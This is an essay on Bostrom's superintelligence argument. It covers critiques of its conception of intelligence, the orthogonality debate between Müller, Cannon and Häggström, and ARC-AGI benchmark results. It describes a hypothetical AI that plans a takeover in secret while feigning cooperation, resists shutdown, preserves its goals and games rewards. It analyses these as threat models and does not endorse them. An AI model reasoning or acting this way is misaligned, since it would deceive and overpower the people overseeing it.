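| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Human-like reasoning, forecasting, plus experiments |
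| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover | Any of the five, depending on the business |

Only intelligence amplification appears in the growth equation. The other five belong mainly to step three of the argument, in which the machine outmanoeuvres people.

An AI has one of these superpowers only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A machine more persuasive than any human might still lack the superpower of social manipulation, because it could be less persuasive than all the world's governments, advertisers and journalists together. So a machine could be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition and have none of the superpowers. Running many copies of it at high speed might be enough to reach the threshold, but that is an additional premise.

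Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. In the second, it becomes the main contributor to its own improvement and may develop whichever superpowers it still lacks. Next it makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to be cooperative. Finally it acts openly. The early phases require skill at AI design, while the secret phase requires skill at modelling people and forecasting, and probably language. If the machine doesn't already have these abilities, it has to acquire them during the second phase.

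The scenario requires physical means as well as mental ability. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes the premise that a seed superintelligence has both the cognitive and the physical means to bring any resources on earth under its control. Bostrom uses human history to support the link between intelligence and power. He thinks relatively minor changes in the brain allowed our ancestors to think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate culture, and that these capabilities led to our dominance.

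*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that the much larger increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. A comment on the post suggested that if culture made people powerful, the crucial change may have been in storing and communicating information rather than in general intelligence. Both objections are fair, but neither shows that a machine with a large lead in all six superpowers would be weak.

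### The charge that Bostrom switches meanings

In December 2018, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, published a five-part critique of the book. Fods12 (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, argues that Bostrom uses three conceptions of intelligence and that his argument fails because no single one supports all of it. For short, they can be called breadth, quantity and planning:

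- Breadth is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform.
- Quantity is a measurable amount of general cognitive effectiveness, on a single scale. It is the closest of the three to IQ.
- Planning is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This is roughly what instrumental intelligence means.

Fods12 claims that the argument for rapid growth switches from treating intelligence as breadth to treating it as a quantity. Bostrom can use breadth to say that a superintelligence would be better than people at improving AI, because building AI is one of the tasks that humans perform. But he then says that the machine's rate of improvement depends on its current intelligence, which must be a quantity to go into the equation. If intelligence is a mixture of distinct abilities, there may be no such quantity, and improving it may mean improving each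 ability separately and keeping them in balance. If intelligence is a single quantity, a machine might have plenty of it and pass IQ tests but be useless at building AI.

Fods12 argues that Bostrom's argument about superpowers switches between two conceptions of intelligence, planning and breadth. A machine that was good only at prediction and means-ends reasoning would not necessarily be able to do scientific research, use language competently or manipulate people. A machine with breadth would be much more likely to have these abilities, because it would already exceed people at nearly everything. Fods12 adds that Bostrom returns to planning when he defends the orthogonality thesis, since a machine with breadth might reflect on its goals and reject absurd ones.

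In a table at the end of the post, Fods12 rates how likely four outcomes are under each conception. With breadth, the machine is highly likely to gain all the superpowers, but a quick takeoff and absurd goals are highly unlikely, and the machine is unlikely to keep its goals unchanged. With quantity, a quick takeoff is likely, all the superpowers are highly unlikely, and absurd goals and unchanged goals are unclear. With planning, absurd goals and unchanged goals are likely, all the superpowers are highly unlikely, and a quick takeoff is unclear. Fods12 admits the ratings are vague and subjective, but holds that no conception makes all four outcomes plausible.

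### Does the argument equivocate?

A machine can have several of these properties at once, although the table treats the conceptions as rivals by describing a machine that has one and lacks the others. A commentator can credit a decathlete's win in one event to speed and in another to strength without changing the meaning of "athletic". A machine that surpasses people in virtually all domains is also better at planning, since planning is one of those domains. In his opening chapter, Bostrom combines breadth and planning when he describes general intelligence as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains.

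So the argument about superpowers need not rely on equivocation. If the machine is superintelligent by the strict definition, it has the broad set of skills that Fods12 says it needs, though perhaps not at the level of a superpower. Rating all the superpowers "highly likely" is too generous to Bostrom, because surpassing every individual is easier than surpassing civilization.

The charge about growth is more serious, because broad ability need not be a single quantity that can grow. One commenter on the post replied with a version of Good's argument, in which an AI that beats people at every cognitive task is also better at improving each of its abilities. Fods12 agreed that such an AI would be better than people at designing AI. But being good at something may have little to do with being able to improve it. For example, skill at playing chess may not help with designing a chess program.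 The rate of improvement therefore need not rise in proportion to intelligence.

This is a good objection to a proof of exponential growth, but it doesn't make a quick takeoff "highly unlikely". Growth needs only one ability that can be used to increase itself. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, credits this point to Chalmers. Skill at designing AI is the obvious candidate, and a machine with broad abilities has it.

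Two commenters also denied that growth requires a single quantity. One thought that an AI could make progress on several variables at once. The other argued that abilities that reinforce each other can undergo runaway growth together, as a system of linear equations does when all its eigenvalues (roughly, the growth rates of the system as a whole) are positive. Fods12 accepted that this is possible but answered that Bostrom does not discuss it, that abilities might just as well inhibit one another, and that the interactions among dozens of them could be very complex.

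A small example shows what each side gets right. Let $x$ be a machine's AI design skill and $y$ its skill at modelling people, both starting at 1:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.5x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 0.2y + cx$$

Each ability grows by itself at its own rate, and $c$ is the effect of design skill on modelling people. It is positive if better design skill helps the machine model people. It could be negative if design work takes up computing power that the machine needs for practice on people.

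| Year | $x$ | $y$, if $c = 0.1$ | $y$, if $c = 0$ | $y$, if $c = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 148 | 54 | 7.4 | 0 (since year 4.6) |

The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.2 for every value of $c$, so the commenter's condition holds in all three columns. The commenters are right that an explosion doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence, since design skill explodes in every case. But skill at modelling people may keep up, fall far behind or disappear, so Fods12 is right that the interactions matter. An explosion in design skill produces a superintelligence only if its effect on the other abilities is positive and large enough.

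Commenters disagreed about whether a few general skills could have this effect. One cited Tim Ferriss, a writer who used methods for "learning to learn" to pick up several languages, invest successfully and write a bestseller. Another suspected such stories are mostly survivorship bias, because we don't hear from people who used the same methods and failed. Fods12 thought both human intelligence and the history of AI pointed to many separate functions and task-specific improvements. That described AI better in 2018 than it does now, when a single language model can translate, write code and answer exam questions. Still, the burden of proof was on Bostrom, and showing that a few general factors are possible does not meet it.

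### From one ability to the rest

Bostrom's definition is therefore consistent, and the dispute is about how a machine with one ability would gain all the others. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he expects that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, and that an AI with strong research skills might be able to build its own social skills. *Superintelligence (2020)*, a reader's summary of the chapter on the Productivity Readers blog, quotes the general claim that a system that can increase its own intelligence has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach".

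This bootstrapping argument gives a reason to expect a positive $c$. Suppose an AI designs AI better than any human team but is bad at dealing with people. If it noticed that it kept failing to persuade anyone, it could collect records of conversations and negotiations, train a new component on them, and test and revise the design until the component predicted people's reactions. It would then have an ability it lacked at the start. The argument doesn't require "intelligence" to mean two things, because it specifies both the ability the AI starts with and the one it acquires.

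It matters a lot which ability an AI has first. Skill at designing AI is the most direct starting point. As Fods12 says, planning alone would not be enough, unless the machine could find someone or something to do the designing. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI that could only trade shares but earned enough to hire people for everything else. Another reader thought the world would shut down electronic trading before it let one trader become so dominant. An AI that relies on money therefore depends on what people let it do, while one that redesigns itself needs less cooperation, at least until it runs short of hardware.

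The argument also needs a supply of data. Benthall's paper makes the best case that this could be a serious limit, at least for forecasting and modelling people. He treats prediction as an application of Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing data $D$:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

A system can predict better by computing the formula more accurately, computing it faster, starting with a better prior $P(H)$ or getting better data. Accuracy cannot improve once the calculation is perfect, and hardware limits speed. Benthall thinks that a system cannot intelligently improve its prior by itself, because the prior is by definition the probabilities it assigns before learning from data. Further improvement then depends on better data, which the system has to get from the world.

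Suppose an AI has to predict whether an official will accept an offer, and its only information is that 30% of similar officials do. Perfect reasoning gives a probability of 30%, and redesigning the AI can't improve that estimate without more information. If the AI then reads a letter from the official that someone who would accept is three times as likely to write as someone who would refuse, the probability rises to about 56%.

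Benthall concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely enough to neglect, though he says his argument isn't decisive. The conclusion seems too strong. Accuracy and speed have limits, but we can't infer from this how close existing systems are to them, and a machine may be able to learn far more from existing records than people have. In AI research, much of the data comes from experiments that run on computers, so an AI with enough computing power can produce its own. Data about people are harder to get. A comment on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that information about a world without a particular agent may be less useful to that agent than what it learns by acting, so even complete records of how people have treated one another might not reveal how they would treat a particular machine.

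Experiments and construction also take time. In Part 2, Fods12 argues that new technologies need prototypes and physical tests, most of which no computer could simulate, and that a machine would also need factories, energy, raw materials and lawyers to obtain permits. Its specialised parts would need trial and error before they worked well together. One commenter replied with a scenario from Yudkowsky, in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory, receives proteins by post, and has advanced nanotechnology a few days later. Fods12 answered that an AI would need far more material than a laboratory could post in a few days. A definition of intelligence can't settle this disagreement, which depends on facts about chemistry and manufacturing.

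These delays mainly weaken the fastest version of the argument. Fods12 treats a fast takeoff as lasting days or even hours, but the reconstruction in *Superintelligence 6* allows anything from minutes to years. Bootstrapping that takes years could still produce all six superpowers. During those years, however, people could study the machine, restrict its access to data and hardware, or build other AI systems to compete with it. The machine would have to respond using only the abilities it had acquired so far.

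## The dispute over whether any level of intelligence can serve any goal

Step four of the argument concerns what a superintelligent machine would do with its abilities. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that machines will become more moral as they perform better. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts this assumption. It holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so we can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from how intelligent it is.

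A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Bostrom's examples of final goals a machine could have include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximizer, which has become the standard example, turns the whole earth into paperclips, including the people on it, because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to stop.

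Bostrom's phrase "more or less any" allows for exceptions, such as the goal of being stupid. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal in every environment. In the weak version, the two only have to be compatible in some environment. Both versions imply that a superintelligence's intelligence doesn't rule out a bad goal, but neither implies that it will probably have one.

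The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held a similar view, that people can reason well in pursuit of any end. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom closer to Hume than to Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, recent philosophers who hoped that the capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to moral insight.

### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

Fods12 complained in 2018 that Bostrom switches to a narrower conception of intelligence when he defends the thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turned a similar complaint into a formal objection. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction, as follows:

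1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. (They call this the singularity claim.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different sense in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, since Bostrom says in defending it that he means roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. With $g$ for general and $i$ for instrumental, the argument becomes:

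1. $\text{Superintelligent}_g$ AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of $\text{intelligence}_i$ can go with any goals.
3. So $\text{superintelligent}_{g,i}$ AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

This version is invalid, because the second premise no longer establishes which goals a generally intelligent machine can have. Müller and Cannon say the argument still fails if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because the thesis would then hold for only that part of the machine's intelligence, and the other parts might restrict its goals. Similarly, a typist of any speed can hold any political opinion, but a fast typist who has also studied politics might have ruled some opinions out.

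The argument would be valid if both premises used "intelligence" in the same sense, so Müller and Cannon try each sense in turn. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see this as a mistake, and a machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon object that the thesis, as they read it, denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. They don't claim that more intelligent beings are automatically more ethical.

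If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim looks doubtful instead. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays chess and Go far better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it takes only the board into account. To become dangerous, a chess machine would have to factor in how electricity, computing power and its own survival affect its play. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame, meaning roughly a wider set of things that the system treats as relevant. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a dangerous machine needs the general's kind of intelligence, and that a machine with it could also question whether its goal is worth having.

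### The Go-playing AI

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and vastly improved version of a Go program, which is instrumentally superintelligent and wants to win at Go. They think the standard argument requires it to have some thoughts but not others. These are some of their examples:

| Thoughts the AI is supposed to have | Thoughts the AI is supposed never to have |
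|---|---|
| It could win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| It can't win if someone turns it off. | It is responsible for its actions. |
| The more it dominates the world, the better its chances. | World domination may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve its chances. | Some things are more important than winning at Go. |

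A machine that can work out that robbing a bank would help it win a board game already treats a very wide range of things as relevant. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would not also consider whether winning matters, so the line between thinking about how to win and thinking about whether to win seems arbitrary to them. They allow that there may be a continuum of senses of "intelligence" between purely instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection, but they doubt that any sense is both general enough to make the machine dangerous and narrow enough to exclude reflection on its goals. They still think that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

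They are probably right that a dangerous machine could have the thoughts on the right. Step three requires it to model people, and what people do depends partly on what they consider honourable or cruel. A machine that couldn't represent the thought that bribery is dishonourable would be bad at predicting who will take a bribe. But a machine could understand people's scruples without being restrained by them, as a con artist understands those of his victims.

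This was the main disagreement when Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with critics online. Müller and Cannon took the thesis to imply that the machine can't even consider such thoughts. The critics replied that, under the thesis, an agent can consider any thought but need not be motivated by it. The critics seem to be right about Bostrom's wording, which mentions intelligence and final goals but not moral beliefs.

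Some critics also offered AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, as a counterexample, since it would be superintelligent and would never change its goal. This is less convincing because AIXI cannot revise its reward function, as Müller and Cannon had pointed out in their paper. It therefore can't be an example of an agent that reflects on its goal and keeps it.

### Häggström's reply

In the fullest reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that both premises of the argument require only instrumental intelligence.

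Häggström starts with four ways an intelligent agent might fail to give up a bad goal, all of which Müller and Cannon had considered and rejected. The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect on them but not do it, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. Häggström also rejects the first, because a superintelligence can by definition do what people can, and the last, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though nobody knows how often, and would rarely or never revise them.

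His reason is that an agent judges a change of goal by its present goal. To decide whether one goal is better than another, it needs a standard, and until it has changed its goal, the goal it already has provides the standard. Suppose a paperclip maximizer is considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. With some invented numbers, its options might be:

| Choice | Paperclips made | Hectares of forest saved |
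|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch goals | 1,000 | 500,000 |

The machine may know exactly how much forest switching goals would save, and that it would later approve of the change. It still keeps its goal, because doing so would produce a million paperclips instead of a thousand. This tendency is called goal preservation or goal integrity. Defenders list it among the convergent instrumental goals, which are means that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue. Others include survival, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

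The same rule can sometimes lead a machine to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will create and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström count such cases as counterexamples to the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, though not to the weak one.

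The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't simply realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. His answer is consistent, but it makes goal preservation partly a matter of definition. It applies to an agent with a fixed final goal, and leaves open whether a highly intelligent system would have one.

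Häggström next argues that none of the machine's reasoning goes beyond instrumental intelligence, because all of it serves the goal of increasing the number of paperclips, even the reasoning that leads the machine to give up making them. He says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental. If he is right, both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense, and the argument is valid. Müller and Cannon's military example supports him. The general gives up a battle to win the war, which is a change of means, and the example doesn't require her to ask whether the war is worth winning.

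In discussing the Go-playing AI, Häggström distinguishes two meanings of "accessible". A proposition is weakly accessible to an agent that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to an agent that can also conclude that it is. Everything in the right-hand column is weakly accessible to us, and therefore to a superintelligence. It may not all be strongly accessible, because greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept something false. For example, a very intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't come to believe it.

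So it matters whether the moral propositions are true. One is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For an agent whose only aim is to win at Go, Häggström says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If the killing doesn't change the number of wins, its utility is zero and the proposition is false. The machine's intelligence would therefore lead it to reject the proposition.

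Häggström thinks people change their goals more easily because they are confused about what they want, and perhaps have no final goals at all. This is possible but hard to test. When a lawyer gives up her career to play the cello, her behaviour looks the same whether she has discovered what she wanted all along or has come to want something new.

### The question that moral realism leaves open

Häggström admits that moral words might have a meaning that doesn't depend on the agent's goal. If "negative utility" meant more violations of the Ten Commandments, the Go player could discover that killing everybody has negative utility. But it would still need a reason to care. For this, Häggström says, three contested philosophical claims would all have to be true:

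- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, in the form the argument needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths.
- Moral internalism, again in the form needed: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, most of his reply fails, because a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could be expected to give up its goal. He also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

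Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't give it a probability of zero. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true, and that it has a 30% chance of being true. The overall risk is then 7%, which is lower but still serious. Even a true morality might not protect us. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise for such a case, in which people would keep the Milky Way while nearly all the rest of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure.

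Müller and Cannon considered whether defenders could rescue the argument by assuming that no goal is better than any other. They replied that defenders would have to state and justify this assumption, and that the word "risk" would then express only the speaker's own ethics. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts moral realism but still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

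Dung writes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the Tall Order's premises are fairly popular among specialists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of those who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely to reject internalism.

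Dung argues that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. In the strong version he discusses, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. The standard objection is the amoralist, such as an ethics professor who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually admit that such people can exist, but say that they aren't making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. Even if the machine were using moral words without their full meaning, it would still have killed everyone.

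This is a good argument against relying on internalism as philosophers usually understand it, as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. The Tall Order requires the causal claim that understanding morality well enough would make any agent care about it. Few people would say this of every possible mind, though it may be true of many human minds.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

Häggström's case relies heavily on goal preservation, the idea that an agent has reason to keep its goals, which some philosophers now dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). They argue that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. For example, suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers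 it. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She hasn't failed to achieve any goal she had at the time.

Commenters on LessWrong objected that the mistake happens on Monday. One gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she is preventing one. She is failing to do something her goal requires, so she is irrational at that moment, whatever she wants on the second day.

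Another commenter described two ways in which an agent could add up the value of the future:

$$\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_{t_0}$ is how good that state is according to the agent's current goal, and $V_t$ is how good it is according to the agent's goal at time $t$. An agent that maximizes the first sum will normally protect its goal, while an agent that maximizes the second will want to replace its goal with one that is very easy to satisfy, such as wanting the sky to be above the ground.

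In the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss replied that he denied only that abandoning a goal is instrumentally irrational. He agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he found it plausible that people will build AIs that protect their goals for other reasons. He also said that the argument isn't about particular utility functions and doesn't predict what an AI will do.

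The objection about Marian seems right if having a goal includes caring now about how the future turns out, which is how most of the commenters used the word "goal". Gallow also finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving one's desires, even if those desires are chosen at random. But even if Rhyss and his co-authors are right, this gives little reassurance about step four, because a machine that is free to abandon a bad goal may keep it or replace it with another bad one.

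Goal preservation and the other convergent goals also need a separate defence. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin grants that an intelligent agent could have any goal, but argues that Bostrom's conclusions about the means that agents with different goals would share still require an account of what it is to promote a goal.

### Reasoning about ends and being moved by it

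Müller and Cannon disagree with Häggström partly about whether reasoning about ends belongs to intelligence, which is to some extent a choice of words. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence, and describes hypothetical machines that can dissent from the goals people give them. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) treats this ability as part of wisdom and uses "intelligence" only for optimizing within a given goal. Describing a paperclip maximizer as unwise rather than as lacking some intelligence doesn't change how it behaves.

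Defining intelligence to include good judgement about ends could make the orthogonality thesis false, but it wouldn't make anyone safer. Superintelligence would be harder to achieve, and a machine that lacked only this judgement might still have all the abilities that step three requires. Dung notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were better than people in some strategically important domains.

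The other part of the disagreement is whether reasoning about its goals leads an agent to change them, which is a question about how minds work. The evidence from humans is mixed. Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes change their goals after reflection. But very intelligent people have reflected for a lifetime and ended up with quite different goals from one another, so reflection need not make people's goals converge. Dung adds that final goals may be more like basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise.

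Häggström pictures a machine's goal as moving through the space of possible goals as the machine reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. He also allows for possibilities between these extremes. There might be a limited number of places where the goal could settle, some good for people and some terrible. Designers would then have to start the machine with a goal that leads to one of the good ones.

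Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic has to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes close to this. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario separates intelligence from values absolutely, whereas what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. These are reasons to doubt that an agent could become broadly intelligent with just any goal. But an agent that needs to survive can still treat others terribly, and machines don't have to learn the way animals do.

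Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that its designers specify. Researchers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any such reward, including a video-game score. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Becoming highly skilled at this pointless task did not make them stop doing it.

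This supports the orthogonality thesis for narrow skills. Dung leaves open whether many different rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. He also doubts how far the evidence applies to systems trained in other ways, whose final goals are harder to identify. If only some rewards can produce such broad ability, a superintelligence could have only some goals, though these might still include dangerous ones.

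## Human-like reasoning and the ARC-AGI tests

AI systems that excel at one video game have usually practiced it a great deal. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because designers can give a system any level of skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, across tasks it was not prepared for. Suppose two people start with the same relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. The first is more intelligent by this definition.

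Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, does not penalise an agent for what it knows at the start. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises Chollet's definition but questions whether everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to this kind of efficiency. Still, the definition fits human-like reasoning well.

### How a task works

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks use no language and assume only basic ideas that people have from very early in life, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. Each task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old tasks should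 not help with new ones.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe a simple task with grids of three rows and three columns. Each row of the input has one grey cell. With colours chosen for illustration, a demonstration and a test might be:

| Row | Demonstration input | Demonstration output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey on the right | All green | Grey in the middle |
| 2 | Grey in the middle | All yellow | Grey on the left |
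| 3 | Grey on the left | All red | Grey on the left |

A solver might first notice that every output row has a single colour, then look for something in the input that varies in the same way, and find that the position of the grey cell does. The other demonstrations confirm that right always goes with green, middle with yellow and left with red, so the answer to the test is a yellow row above two red ones.

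Other rules fit the same demonstrations. One comes from a program that other researchers wrote to generate more examples of this task. It allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. A solver would have little reason to think of this rule. The task has one right answer only for solvers who share people's sense of which rule is simplest.

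### From puzzles to games

AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new tasks have the same format, but their rules have several steps or depend on one another. A typical task takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation tested over 400 untrained people, and ARC Prize (2025) reported that each task was solved by at least two of them within two attempts. At launch, language models without a reasoning stage scored 0%, and the public reasoning systems scored in single digits.

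ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out what to aim for, and planning. Of the 135 games, 110 are private so that developers cannot train on them.

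The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the level score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as people gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that finishes all of them with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. Another that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, although it never finishes the game.

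The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The foundation dropped the games that didn't meet this standard. An average person would score much lower than 100%. OpenAI estimated from the logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. In May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two newer models in its title were still below half a percent. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which runs to 20 November 2026, records what happened next:

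| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
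| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Inkling 2 Small and the DeepSeek model solve nearly all the original puzzles but make little progress in the games. So even tests that one foundation designed around one definition of intelligence can give very different results for the same model. The last column needs some caution because the page gives one figure per model without naming the test conditions, which matter a great deal.

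### Two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score came from using a different harness, which is the software around a model that feeds it a task, manages its memory and carries out its actions.

The foundation originally wanted to keep harnesses out of its official scores, because people can build their own solutions into them. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game but 0% on another. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both.

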